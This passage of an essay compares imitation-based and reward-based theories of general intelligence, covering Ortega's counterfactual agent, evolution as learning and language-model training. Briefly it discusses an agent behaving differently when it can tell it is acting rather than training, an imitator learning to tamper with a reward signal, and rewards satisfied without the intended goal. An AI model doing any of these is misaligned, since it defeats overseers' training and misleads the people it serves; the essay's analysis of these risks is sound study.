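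Suppose the world is writing a worksheet about squares: 3 → 9, 5 → 25, 7 → . Either the world or the agent can fill the slot after each arrow. If the world writes 49, Ortega calls this a third-party action. It fills a slot the agent could have filled, and the agent can read it and learn from it. If the agent has to fill the slot, the correct answer is the counterfactual action, which is what the world's generator would write if it continued from a copy of the transcript up to that slot.

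### Why the agent must not know whose turn it is

A learner that predicts well while others write may still behave differently when it has to write. Suppose a visible mark appears before every slot that the agent has to fill, and compare two programs, "the answer is the square" and "the answer is the square, but 0 after a mark". Both correctly predict everything the agent doesn't write itself, and the agent's own zeros don't count as evidence, so no evidence ever distinguishes them. If the second program is 10 bits longer, it keeps about a thousandth of the weight, and the agent will always write a wrong 0 in about one of every thousand answers. On another reference machine, the second program could be the shorter one, and most of the agent's answers would then be wrong.

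Ortega avoids this by having the gate choose at random whether the agent or the world fills each slot, picking the agent with probability ρ. The probability may depend on what the agent has already seen, but the choice must not depend on the hidden answer, and the agent must settle on its prediction before it can know the choice. The world's answers are then a fair sample of all the answers, including those the agent has to give.

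This fills a gap in the case for ACI, because Chater and Vitányi's guarantee doesn't cover an agent that takes over from the original source. But ACI's supervised and unsupervised stages don't satisfy the coin-toss condition. People fill every slot in the supervised stage and the agent fills every slot in the unsupervised stage, and the agent may be able to tell which stage it is in.

### From the world's answers to the agent's

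The theorem compares the agent's probabilities with the true ones at every slot. Let Δ be M's expected extra loss on the answer in a slot, compared with a forecaster who knows the world's generator μ. If only one answer is correct and M gives it probability q, then Δ = −ln q. Δ depends only on the history before the slot, not on who fills it.

The proof first limits the sum of Δ over the slots that the world fills. The answers in these slots are part of what the world writes, and the loss bound for Solomonoff induction limits M's total extra loss on everything the world writes to −ln w(μ). This holds whatever actions the agent takes, because the weights depend only on the world's responses. If μ takes 100 bits, the limit is 100 · ln 2, or about 69.3.

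The agent's own slots never reveal the right answer, so this argument doesn't apply to them directly. The transfer lemma relates the agent's total to the world's. If a slot has Δ = 0.2 and the agent writes with probability 0.9, the slot contributes on average 0.9 · 0.2 = 0.18 to the agent's total and 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.02 to the world's. The ratio is 9 for any Δ, because the coin toss doesn't depend on the answer. In general, if ρ is the same at every slot, the agent's expected total is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the world's.

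When there is one correct answer, the agent gives a wrong one with probability 1 − q, which is never more than −ln q. The expected number of mismatches over an infinite run is therefore at most

ρ/(1 − ρ) · ln 2 · (length of μ in bits).

| Share of slots the agent fills | Limit on expected mismatches for a 100-bit generator |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 8 |
| 1 in 2 | 69 |
| 9 in 10 | 624 |
| 99 in 100 | 6,862 |

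If the share varies, the limit follows from the largest possible value of ρ/(1 − ρ). If the world's answers are random, a mismatch is not necessarily a mistake, so the theorem instead limits how often the agent's probabilities are far from the true ones. For a 100-bit generator and half the slots, the two are expected to differ by more than 10 percentage points at most about 3,466 times.

These limits are far lower than Hutter's bound for an AIXI that looks one step ahead. His bound is about 10^30 errors for a 100-bit sequence, though he suspected it was loose. A third-party action reveals the right answer, which a reward of 0 usually doesn't.

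The choice of reference machine also matters less than it does for AIXI. If a different machine makes the generator 50 bits longer, this adds at most 35 expected mismatches when the agent fills half the slots. A dogmatic prior can trap AIXI because AIXI never tries the action that would refute the prior. Here the world shows the agent right answers it might never have tried.

However, the 100 bits have to describe everything the world writes, including the questions and any other text. If a simple rule for the answers is embedded in a world that takes a million bits to describe, the limit for half the slots is about 693,000 mismatches. The real number may be much lower, but the theorem doesn't prove this. The theorem also limits only the total number of mismatches, so the agent can't know when it has made its last mistake.

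Ortega also proves that such a world exists for any computable function from questions to answers. Every question comes up infinitely often, and new ones keep appearing. If each question has one correct answer, the number of mismatches is finite with probability 1, so from some point on the agent answers even new questions correctly the first time, which it couldn't do by memorising answers.

### Reward maximisation as one pattern among many

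One of these functions could take a description of a small decision problem, including its rewards, and return the plan with the highest expected reward. An agent that learns this function behaves like a reward maximiser on such problems. Another function could return a plan that satisfies a safety rule, or an apology when one is called for. Ortega divides the questions into types, each with its own function. A single program can identify a question's type and apply the matching function, so the combined function is also computable and the same theorem covers it.

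AIXI uses examples only if they help it obtain reward, whereas Ortega's agent treats reward as another observation and acts on it only if the transcript supports a pattern of doing so. Suppose the transcript shows drivers passing signs that give a score for each road. The agent learns to take the road with the highest score if the drivers always do, but it ignores the scores if the drivers ignore them.

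The function doesn't have to satisfy the axioms that a reward requires. No reward exactly represents Bob's limit on his risk of a fine, but a program can calculate which of the available routes he should take, so the agent can learn the rule.

The agent has no built-in reason to seize a reward signal, since it doesn't value reward for its own sake, but it can learn to do so by imitation. If it learns to maximise the number on the kitchen robot's wire by any means, it will reproduce that behaviour, including any tampering. The agent can't imitate AIXI itself, which isn't computable, but it can imitate a program that plans a limited number of steps ahead.

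Ortega's agent also needs no discount or horizon, which removes Hutter's arbitrary choice. Instead, the gate determines how much activity makes up one action before the world responds. The gate's designer has to make a similar choice, because the gate's design affects which consequences the agent can learn about.

### What the theorem leaves out

Ortega describes two ways the gate can invalidate the guarantee. The first is selection bias. Suppose a driving instructor takes over whenever the right action is to accelerate and leaves the pupil in control whenever it is to brake. The instructor's examples then all show acceleration, so a pupil who can't yet tell which action is needed learns to accelerate when braking is right. The second is that the agent may recognise its own turn in advance, as with the marks on the worksheet. This is hard to prevent in practice, because a machine at work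 usually receives different inputs from a machine in training.

He also states that the results guarantee neither high reward nor safety. They limit how often the agent departs from the target, but a single departure can be a disaster. Someone can correct 69 mistakes on a worksheet, but a surgeon's first mistake may be fatal, and the theorem counts it as one mismatch. The theorem also compares the agent with the target only within the history that actually occurs. If the agent's first answer causes a disaster, its later answers are compared with what the world would have written after that disaster. Cohen and colleagues address this problem more directly, because their theorem compares whole histories with those the demonstrator would have produced.

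No computer can run the ideal agent, because it has to draw actions from a mixture that no program can calculate. Ortega assumes that the agent can make these draws. A draw may also fail, because some programs in the mixture stop in the middle of an action. Ortega applies Legg's result about predictors to show that computable substitutes for the agent have to keep growing as they become more general.

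### When the demonstrator is absent or wrong

Both guarantees depend on someone continuing to supply the right answers. In Ortega's model, the error bound grows to infinity as ρ approaches 1, and there is no bound if the agent fills every slot. The agent can't reduce its need for answers over time without losing the simple form of the bound. The imitator of Cohen and colleagues needs fewer answers as it learns, but they don't prove that it eventually needs none. If its models disagree and nobody is there to ask, its definition doesn't specify an action.

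The counterfactual action is still mathematically defined when the demonstrator is absent, because μ gives a probability to every continuation. But μ describes what would be written in the world, and without a demonstrator that might be nothing useful. The agent therefore shares ACI's difficulty with tasks that nobody can yet do. Ortega says he chose this definition of the counterfactual for mathematical convenience and that others are possible.

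The theorem's conditions allow the demonstrator to make mistakes. Like ACI, the agent copies these mistakes, which counts as success under the theorem. If a third of the doctors in a transcript recommend an outdated treatment and nothing distinguishes them from the others, the agent learns to recommend it a third of the time. It could learn to correct such errors only if the transcript contained a pattern of correction, such as a senior doctor who reviews the answers and fills some of the slots, and somebody would still have to choose that doctor.

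## Natural selection as a learner and as a maker of rewards

An imitator can only copy what somebody already does. For living organisms, Algorithmic Common Intelligence gives natural selection the role of demonstrator, since selection produced eyes and brains without a teacher. Whether selection can fill that role depends on how much it can learn and on what an organism inherits, because no animal is born with a record of its ancestors' lives.

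### Selection has the form of Bayes' rule

The replicator equation describes a large population of types that reproduce at different rates. Let xᵢ be the share of type i, and let its fitness wᵢ be the average number of offspring that each member leaves. The share of type i in the next generation is

xᵢ′ = xᵢ · wᵢ / w̄, where w̄ = Σ xₖ · wₖ is the average fitness of the population.

Bayes' rule updates the weights of hypotheses in the same way. Shalizi's *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) and Harper's *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) pointed this out independently. Shares correspond to weights, and fitness corresponds to the probability of the data under a hypothesis (its likelihood). Average fitness corresponds to the total by which Bayes' rule divides.

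| Type | Share now | Fitness | Share × fitness | Share after one generation | Share after two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.65 |

The products add up to 1.9, which is the average fitness. Unlike fitness, a likelihood can't exceed 1, but only the ratios matter. Someone who began with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on three hypotheses, and then saw data to which those hypotheses gave probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1, would end up with the same numbers.

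The loss bound for Solomonoff's mixture carries over to selection. A population made up entirely of type C would quadruple every generation. The mixed population starts with a 0.2 share of C, so it always has at least a fifth as many members as the pure one would have had. Starting with the wrong types therefore reduces the population by at most a factor of five, however long selection runs, just as the mixture's extra loss never exceeds −log₂ of the true hypothesis's weight.

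In the replicator equation, the change in each type's share of the population is the Bayesian update, so no individual has to reason. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) distinguishes this idea from models in which players use Bayes' rule to infer an opponent's strategy and selection then acts on the players.

### Where the likeness ends

Bayesian updating always follows the replicator equation, but many populations that follow the equation aren't doing Bayesian updating. This is because a type's fitness may depend on how common the other types are, whereas how well a hypothesis predicts the data doesn't depend on how many people believe it.

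Suppose birds learn to spot whichever colour of moth is common, so that each colour's fitness is 2 minus its share. With 80 per cent grey moths and 20 per cent brown, the fitnesses are 1.2 and 1.8, and the grey share falls to 73 per cent in one generation and keeps falling towards 50. Harper proves that a population near such a stable state moves closer to it every generation, as measured by relative entropy. For the moths, the relative entropy falls from 0.32 bits to 0.17 in the first generation. This resembles the way a Bayesian learner's beliefs approach the truth, except that the truth doesn't depend on those beliefs. The moths' stable state exists only because each colour's success depends on the other's numbers.

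Mutation also changes the shares. Suppose 10 per cent of each type's offspring mutate, split equally between the other two types. After selection, the shares of 0.26, 0.32 and 0.42 become 0.27, 0.32 and 0.41. The best type loses some of its share even though selection did not act against it. Mutation can also bring back a type that had disappeared, whereas Bayes' rule never revives a hypothesis with a weight of zero.

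A population with mutation resembles a Bayesian who expects the truth to change, so *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (Iacovacci, 2026) goes too far in concluding that the Bayesian analogy breaks down here. *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* (2024) describes alternating mutation and selection as a sequential filter, the method a navigation system uses to follow a moving car. The filter spreads some probability to nearby positions because the car may have moved, then updates on the next reading. Mutation corresponds to the spreading and selection to the update. If the environment is constant, the expectation of change is wrong, and the population keeps producing unfit offspring as a result. The match is exact only if the environment changes in the way the mutation rates imply, and there is no reason why it should.

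Iacovacci's own proposal is that each mutation is a small experiment. The mutant offspring is the treated case, its parent is the control, and the difference in fitness is the effect of the mutation. He proves that the change in average fitness from one generation to the next is

(variance of fitness) / w̄ + (average of fitness × expected effect of mutation) / w̄.

In the example, selection contributes +0.68 and mutation −0.04. The experiment is fair because point mutations arise, to a first approximation, regardless of whether they will help, much as the coin toss in Ortega's gate doesn't depend on the hidden answer. The proof assumes asexual organisms, a constant environment and fitness that doesn't depend on the other types, so it would not cover the moths. It also assumes an infinite population, and Iacovacci criticises the Bayesian analogy partly for this limit.

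Real populations are finite, and chance can remove the best type. J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1927 that a single new mutant with a fitness advantage of 1 per cent has about a 2 per cent chance of spreading. Its few early carriers usually die without descendants for reasons unrelated to the mutation. A Bayesian learner that discarded the true hypothesis 98 times out of 100 would perform poorly. Finite size also limits how many hypotheses a population can hold. Solomonoff's mixture gives a 100-bit program a weight of 2^(−100). A population would need about 10³⁰ members to include one individual of that type, roughly the estimated number of bacteria on Earth.

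The dominance argument therefore explains little about evolution in practice, because it requires the right type to be present from the start, and the difficult part of evolution is producing that type.

### What selection can reach in a reasonable time

In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant turned that difficulty into a mathematical problem. Suppose a cell can detect n substances and has to decide when to make a certain protein. Each combination of substances has a best decision, and the ideal function f always gives it. The cell's genome encodes the function r that the cell actually follows. If each decision is written as +1 or −1, the performance of r is the average of f(x) · r(x) over the conditions x that the cell meets. Performance is 1 if the cell always decides correctly, −1 if it never does, and 0 if it is right half the time.

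Each generation goes as follows:

1. Mutation produces a limited number of variants of r.
2. Each variant meets a limited number of random conditions, which give an estimate of its performance.
3. If some variants beat r by at least a margin t, one of them takes over. If none does, the next r is one that performs about as well as the old one, possibly the old one itself.

A class of functions is evolvable if this process reaches performance above 1 − ε with probability above 1 − ε, for every ideal function in the class and from any starting point. The population, the number of generations and the number of conditions tested must all be bounded by a polynomial in n and 1/ε. For n = 50, n³ trials would be 125,000, while 2ⁿ trials would be about 10¹⁵.

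Valiant proves that the rule "make the protein only if all of these substances are present" is evolvable when every combination of substances is equally common. Each mutation adds a substance to the list, removes one or replaces one with another. For example, if the right list is A, B and C, a mutation can replace the irrelevant substance D with C.

| The cell makes the protein | Share of wrong decisions | Performance |
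| --- | --- | --- |
| always | 7/8 | −0.75 |
| if D is present | 1/2 | 0 |
| if A and D are present | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| if A, B and D are present | 1/8 | 0.75 |
| if A, B, C and D are present | 1/16 | 0.875 |
| if A, B and C are present | 0 | 1 |

Every row improves on the one before. Adding the irrelevant D helps at first because the cell then makes the protein less often, and dropping D helps at the end. Starting from any reasonably short list, selection adds missing substances and removes surplus ones, so the population improves without needing a large, lucky change.

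Parity functions, by contrast, require the cell to make the protein if an odd number of the substances on an unknown list are present. If the list is A, B and C, a cell that uses only A and B is right exactly half the time, as is a cell that uses A, B, C and D or any other wrong list. Every wrong list has a performance of 0 and only the right one has a performance of 1, so a mutation that brings the cell closer to the right list without reaching it does not improve performance. With 50 substances there are about 10¹⁵ lists to try. Valiant shows that no other way of encoding the functions in the genome avoids this problem.

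Parity isn't difficult for a learner that sees individual cases, each with its right answer. The learner can treat the cases as linear equations and solve for the list after a little more than n of them. Selection fails because it gets only a total. An organism's offspring reflect how well it did over its whole life and don't show which of its decisions were wrong.

*Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions* (Feldman, 2011) restates a result that makes this exact. Feldman proved in 2008 that a class of functions is evolvable exactly when it can be learned from correlational statistical queries, up to polynomial factors. In each query, the learner chooses a function φ with values between −1 and 1 and receives the average of φ(x) · f(x), with a small error, where f is the ideal function. This average measures how well φ would perform as a candidate, and the learner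 never sees individual cases. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) extends the equivalence to ideal functions that change slowly over time.

The positive results are also more fragile than the example suggests. Valiant left open whether anything interesting could evolve under every distribution of conditions, which would let evolution continue when the conditions change. Feldman proves that even the simple "all of these substances" rules can't. He constructs distributions under which queries of this kind can't practically distinguish the target from a constant function. The failure depends on decisions being all-or-nothing. If a cell can make an intermediate amount of protein and the harm grows with the square of the error, these rules can evolve under every distribution, and so can weighted votes of the inputs that leave a clear margin between yes and no. Feldman remarks that gene expression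 varies continuously, so this version may be closer to biology. *Attribute-Efficient Evolvability of Linear Functions* (2013) adds that, under many distributions, functions that depend on only a few inputs can evolve in a number of generations that doesn't grow with the number of irrelevant inputs.

A polynomial number can still be very large, though. In Valiant's proof, each variant is tested on roughly (n/ε)⁶ conditions. For 50 substances and ε = 0.1, that is more than 10¹⁶, which exceeds the number of lists in the parity problem. The proof shows only that this many conditions are enough, so evolution may need far fewer, but the theorem alone doesn't show that the process fits into the history of life.

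Simulations have added little so far. Fidalgo and Ye (2025), in *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm*, simulated the process with up to 50 inputs. Parity evolved only with five inputs, where there are 32 lists to try. The "all of these" rules evolved almost at once, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because a rule that requires many inputs to be present is rarely satisfied, so two such rules with quite different lists agree nearly all the time.

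### Is selection a universal learner?

Solomonoff's mixture can learn any computable function from cases with answers, but natural selection can't do the same in a feasible number of trials. A parity rule over 50 inputs takes about 50 bits to specify, plus a constant, so the mixture makes at most about that many wrong predictions when its description includes nothing else. A population that learns only from total performance may need 10¹⁵ trials to learn the same rule. The mixture also has unlimited computing time, but that doesn't explain the gap, because any laptop can learn the rule from cases with answers by solving linear equations. The population is slower because its only feedback is total performance.

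Valiant proposes that evolution nevertheless produced complicated organisms by working in stages. Once a rule has evolved, the next rule can use its output as an input. Suppose an organism benefits from detecting whether exactly one of A and B is present. A rule with only two inputs is easy to find by trial. If the organism later benefits from detecting whether exactly one of that signal and C is present, a second small step yields the parity of all three. A long series of such steps could produce the parity of 50 substances, provided that every intermediate result is useful when it appears. Valiant calls this "evolvable target pursuit" and suggests that it would also explain why organisms consist of identifiable modules.

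Learning by selection then depends heavily on the environment, which has to present tasks in an order that selection can follow. The theory of AIXI assumes only that the world is computable, whereas a theory of selection as a general learner needs the much stronger assumption that the world rewards the right intermediate steps.

### Evolving programs with an oracle

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin removed the limits on computing that Valiant imposed. In *Proving Darwin* (2012), he describes a population of one organism, which is a program that prints a whole number and stops. That number is the organism's fitness. A mutation is also a program. It takes the organism's code as input and prints new code, so it can rewrite the whole organism at once. Shorter mutations are more likely, with the same weights as in Solomonoff's prior. If the new program prints a larger number, it replaces the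 old one.

The goal sounds trivial but has no upper limit. Let B(N) be the largest number that any program of up to N bits can print before it stops. This function eventually outgrows every computable function, so no fixed recipe can keep up with it, and an organism that reaches B(N) for larger and larger N must keep acquiring new mathematical information. Chaitin compares how many mutations different methods need to reach B(N):

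| N | Best mutations, chosen in order | Random mutations, improvements kept | Exhaustive search from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General rule | about N | between N² and N³ | about 2^N |
| 10 | 10 | 100 to 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 to 125,000 | 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 to 1,000,000 | 10³⁰ |

The figures ignore constant factors. They support Darwin's central idea in this setting, because random change with accumulated improvements is far closer to intelligent planning than to blind search.

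The proof uses the number Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen program eventually stops. Its first N binary digits are enough to determine which programs of up to N bits stop, and so to calculate B(N). The organism stores an underestimate of Ω. It runs all programs in parallel until enough of them have stopped to account for the estimate, then prints a number larger than any of their outputs. Mutation number K raises the estimate by 2^(−K). If the new estimate is still below Ω, the organism prints a number at least as large as before. If the new estimate is too high, the organism waits forever for programs that never stop, and the mutation fails.

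Applying mutations 1, 2, 3 and so on in order settles one digit of Ω per mutation, so N digits take N steps. Random mutation takes longer because each of these mutations has to come up by chance. Specifying the number K takes slightly more than log₂ K bits, so mutation K comes up slightly less often than once in K draws. Getting all N mutations in order therefore takes a little more than 1 + 2 + … + N draws, or about N²/2.

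Rejecting a mutation requires establishing that the new program will never stop, which no computer can do in general. Chaitin assumes an oracle that can, which makes the model incomputable, like AIXI. Each of the oracle's answers reveals whether an estimate of Ω is too high, which is exactly the information the organism needs. All the information the organism gains about Ω therefore comes from the oracle, and the theorem shows that cumulative selection can accumulate it with little waste.

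The model also guarantees that some short mutation always leads to improvement, whereas in the parity problem no mutation helps until the last one. Chaitin's result thus describes how fast selection can progress when a short, helpful mutation is always available. Programmers who now use a language model to rewrite code in an evolutionary search make similar mutations, but they have to replace the oracle with a time limit.

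### Evolution as learning at many levels

In *Toward a theory of evolution as multilevel learning*, Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues (2022) propose more broadly that every evolving system reduces some loss, as a neural network does during training. The system's slowly changing variables, such as genes, act as the network's adjustable weights, while its quickly changing variables include the states of the body and its surroundings. Information from the fast variables gradually accumulates in the slow ones, which shape how the fast ones respond. The theory applies this scheme to every level from molecules to ecosystems and treats natural selection as one case of it.

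Nested learning at different speeds fits animals well, since an animal that learns within its lifetime has genes that changed over many lifetimes. The claim about loss is harder to accept as a general law. If three types compete like rock, paper and scissors, their shares of the population can cycle back to their starting values. A loss that depends only on the state of the population can't keep falling throughout such a cycle, so selection isn't reducing any loss of that kind. The loss could be allowed to change over time, but almost any process reduces some loss if the loss can change to suit it. So far the theory is a vocabulary for describing evolution, and it hasn't produced a result like that of Valiant and Feldman, who proved that some functions can evolve and others can't.

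### Goals that evolve while behaviour is learned

Selection can overcome its poor feedback indirectly, by producing organisms that learn from individual events. These organisms need feedback they can observe, such as sweetness, pain or fear, which they feel immediately. An animal never observes its own fitness, because it usually dies before its grandchildren could be counted, and it can't learn from its own death.

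*Why Is Anything Conscious?* (Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica, 2024) builds this into a formal model of organisms. As long as an organism survives, its history defines fit behaviour by example, much as a precedent does in Algorithmic Common Intelligence. In the model, selection also makes some physical states attractive to the organism and others repulsive. This is a definition, not an experimental finding, but computer simulations had already tested something similar.

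David Ackley and Michael Littman published the best-known one in 1991, in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*. Their simulated creatures live on a grid with plants to eat, predators to avoid, and trees and walls. A creature reproduces when it has enough energy and dies if it starves or gets eaten, and nobody scores it. Each creature has two small neural networks. The evaluation network, which is inherited and stays fixed for life, converts what the creature senses into a number for how good its situation is. The action network chooses movements, and the creature inherits only its starting values. Learning then makes a movement more likely in similar situations if the evaluation rises afterward, and less likely if it falls.

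Ackley and Littman compared five kinds of population by how long they lasted before dying out:

- Both evolution and learning operate.
- Only evolution operates, so creatures inherit their behaviour and never change it.
- Only learning operates, guided by evaluation networks set at random.
- The networks are random and never change.
- The creatures move at random.

Populations with both evolution and learning were the most likely to survive to the end of the simulation. More surprisingly, learning alone did better than evolution alone, probably because a goal is easier to find than a behaviour. "Plants are good" takes little to encode, and even a random evaluation network has some chance of favouring plants. A creature that starts with that goal can learn how to reach a plant from wherever it is, whereas an inherited action network has to contain the right movement for every situation.

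The two researchers also let one successful population run far past the original limit. Behaviour that earlier generations had to learn gradually became inborn, which biologists call the Baldwin effect. Once creatures avoided predators by instinct, a faulty evaluation of predators did little harm, so selection no longer corrected it, and the population eventually died out. These results come from one small artificial world, and the order of the five kinds might differ in another, but they show that a reward signal can arise and become useful without anyone designing it.

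### The best reward is often not fitness

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto investigated which reward selection ought to produce. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), they separate a fitness function F, which scores an agent's whole history from outside, from the reward r that the agent receives and learns from. The best reward is the one that leads to the highest fitness on average, over the environments the agent may be born into and the histories that may result:

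r* = arg max(r) E[F(history of an agent that learns from r)].

In place of evolution, the researchers tried many reward functions, let simulated agents live with each, and compared the agents' average fitness. The agents learned by a standard method that gradually estimates how much reward each action leads to in each situation.

One of their worlds has food in one corner of a small grid and water in another. An agent's fitness is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. Eating works only if the agent isn't thirsty, and thirst returns at random soon after each drink. Fitness doesn't count drinking, so the obvious reward is 1 for every step without hunger. Agents with that reward did much worse than agents also rewarded for not being thirsty. An agent rewarded only for eating gets nothing when it finds water, so it must discover by luck the whole sequence of drinking, crossing the grid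 and eating before it learns anything. An agent also rewarded for quenching its thirst can learn half of that sequence separately.

The other world contains boxes that the agent can open, and fitness is the amount of food it eats. In one version, the boxes are empty for the first half of the agent's life, so the agent learns nothing during that time from a reward equal to fitness. The best reward function still rewarded it for opening boxes, so it already had the skill when food appeared. To an observer, the young agent would seem to be playing. Singh and colleagues suggest that curiosity and play in animals could have the same origin, but their experiment shows only that this is possible, because people chose the set of possible rewards.

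In both worlds, the advantage comes from the agent's limitations. If an agent has unlimited computing power and a prior that matches the range of environments it may be born into, a reward equal to fitness leads it to follow the policy with the highest expected fitness, and no other reward could make it do better. AIXI is such an agent when its prior matches the world, so it gains nothing from an extra reward for water, whereas a slow learner with a short life does. Sorg, Singh and Lewis drew the same conclusion in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Bounds* (2010).

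### Reward and selection in the same agent

AIXI receives its reward from outside, while other models trace the standard of right action to selection. This contrast now looks less sharp, because both reward and selection shape animal behavior. Selection determines which reward circuits persist, and those circuits guide what an animal learns. The reward signal comes from inside the body, so it needs no teacher during the animal's life. This supports Pyinya's claim that selection lies behind reward in living things. It also means that a model can treat selection as fundamental without rejecting reward.

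Pyinya's further claim, that everything the ancestors did counts as right, is harder to defend. A creature that inherited only its ancestors' actions would be like the agents in Ackley and Littman's simulation that evolved without learning, and those populations did badly. Inheriting a goal worked better, and it lets an organism find ways of reaching food that no ancestor used. Algorithmic Common Intelligence claimed that the paperclip robot would improve on its examples in this way, but couldn't derive the improvement from copying. A defender could reply that an inherited goal is just a compressed form of the ancestral record, which is how Pyinya describes real organisms. But then the compressed record contains a reward, and an agent that acts on it can have the same problems as a reward maximiser.

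One of these troubles is that the reward stops matching fitness when the world changes. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the best reward depends on the environments the agent may be born into. An agent that enjoys opening boxes would waste its time in a world where the boxes are always empty, and people who inherited a taste for sugar from ancestors who rarely found any now eat too much of it. An animal that pursues such a reward isn't making an error by its own standard. Whether it should pursue survival instead is a moral question that we can't answer with a simulation.

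Tampering is another problem. Millions of years of evolution had shaped the reward circuits of the rats that stimulated their own brains, but those circuits gave no protection against an electrode. Selection can favour animals that resist a particular false reward only after others have succumbed to it and left fewer descendants, so it offers no protection against a new drug.

A designer could imitate selection by searching for a reward that makes a machine behave well, rather than writing down the intended result. Singh and colleagues' experiments suggest that this could help a limited learner a great deal. The search still needs a function F that ranks the resulting histories, and for a machine the designer has to supply F.

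## Examples and rewards in today's trained systems

A designer who searches for a good reward still has to decide what the learner knows when it starts. Developers of large language models train them on human examples first and add rewards later. People who see intelligence as imitation and people who see it as reward maximisation therefore both cite these models as evidence.

Developers first pretrain a neural network on trillions of words, adjusting its internal numbers, or weights, so that it gives a higher probability to the fragment of text that comes next. They then usually train the model on sample conversations and, after that, on rewards. The model generates answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages have begun to use more computation than pretraining.

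Researchers have linked pretraining both to AIXI and to the alternatives that learn from examples. Genewein and colleagues connect it with the prediction half of AIXI, but leave open how far reward training teaches a model the planning half. Ortega treats continuation as the basis of agency and says his account fits language models "unusually well". Algorithmic Common Intelligence fits them less well, because its precedents contain only right actions, while text from the internet also includes people's mistakes and lies.

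Experiments on these models can measure how much worse a limited learner performs without examples or without rewards, but they can't refute either ideal. The theorems assume unlimited computation, so a network may fail because of its size or its training method. Each ideal is also consistent with the other's successes, since AIXI learns from examples when they help it obtain reward, and Ortega's agent can learn to maximise reward from a transcript that shows it how.

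### Do human examples set a ceiling?

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, accept that imitation can make a system competent at many tasks, but doubt that it can produce superhuman ability in fields such as mathematics and science. They argue that developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data that could still improve a strong model, and that this data doesn't include theorems nobody has proved yet.

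Silver and Sutton argue that rewards that depend on human judgement also limit what an agent can learn. If an expert scores a cake recipe by reading it, the agent can't learn that a recipe the expert dislikes makes a better cake. They want "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens after the action, such as whether the people who ate the cake enjoyed it.

Their main example is AlphaProof, a program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. This is good evidence for mathematics, where a checker can reject every invalid proof. Most of the other signals they suggest are easier to satisfy without achieving the intended goal. For example, an assistant rewarded for a student's Spanish exam results may prepare the student for the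 exam without teaching them much Spanish.

Silver and Sutton also recognise that an agent trained on a single fixed reward signal would make a poor general assistant, even if such a signal could produce intelligence, as "Reward is enough" argued. They propose a network that chooses and combines signals according to the user's goal. If the goal were "improve my fitness", the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, then correct the combination using the user's satisfaction. The agent would need less human judgement, but would still depend on it.

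They support their case against relying on human data with a thought experiment. An agent trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and only contact with the world could have corrected that explanation. Genewein and colleagues similarly doubt that a model trained on texts from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity.

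That argument is strong against learning only from a fixed record, but weaker against Ortega's agent, which keeps updating on the world's responses and can run a whole experiment as a single action. However, Ortega's theorem compares the agent with what the world would have written in its place, so it gives no reason to expect the agent to outperform its demonstrators.

Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that constructed a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and proposed a proof of a conjecture about quantum computing. A system that starts from human examples can evidently go beyond them. But leading models are usually trained with both examples and rewards, so we can't tell from these results alone which kind of training made the difference.

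Part of the disagreement is about what AI research should explain. Physics World reports that Silver told an audience in Heidelberg that giving a machine existing human knowledge doesn't answer the deepest question, which is how a machine can learn to solve problems for itself. Someone could agree with him and still think examples are the quickest way to a useful machine.

### Where language models depart from Ortega's agent

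In Ortega's account, a prompt supplies information that makes some programs effectively shorter, so the agent quickly adopts a pattern that suits the task. He also expects training to work best in stages, with basic conventions first and richer patterns later.

Reward training differs from this account because it favours high scores directly instead of treating them as one more observation. Pretraining is closer, but it lacks the coin toss that Ortega's theorem requires. All the text in pretraining comes from the outside world, while the model writes all its own answers in a conversation.

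The model's own output also becomes part of the text it is continuing. If it writes a false statement, it may continue as though a well-informed author had made that statement for a reason. Ortega and his co-authors described this self-delusion in 2021. Genewein and colleagues say newer models are less prone to it, but don't rule out that it could still prove a fundamental obstacle.

### Is pretraining a kind of evolution?

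Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, calls pretraining "crappy evolution" in his interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A zebra can run within minutes of its birth because evolution has already given it most of that ability. Developers can't repeat that process, so they get a capable starting point by training models to imitate documents from the internet. Karpathy says that this produces "ghosts" rather than animals, because the models imitate people and have no evolutionary history of their own.

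Patel objects that evolution passes on a way of finding knowledge, while pretraining passes on the knowledge itself. He puts the human genome at three gigabytes, though at two bits per letter it takes up less than one. Either size is far too small to specify every connection in a brain. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes.

Karpathy partly accepts the objection. He replies that during pretraining the network both memorises facts and develops general procedures, including the ability to pick up a new pattern from a prompt. He thinks the facts may hold models back, and would like to remove much of this knowledge and keep a "cognitive core".

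Patel's distinction matters for the universal models because Ackley and Littman's successful creatures inherited a goal, whereas a pretrained model gets a vast record of behaviour. Pretraining is therefore more like the ancestral record in Algorithmic Common Intelligence than like real inheritance. It most resembles evolution in the general procedures that let a model learn within a conversation while its weights stay fixed.

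Karpathy also gives a practical reason for starting with examples. At OpenAI he worked on agents that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agents pressed keys more or less at random and almost never earned a reward, so they had almost nothing to learn from. Developers now train such agents starting from a language model.

### Rewards without worked solutions

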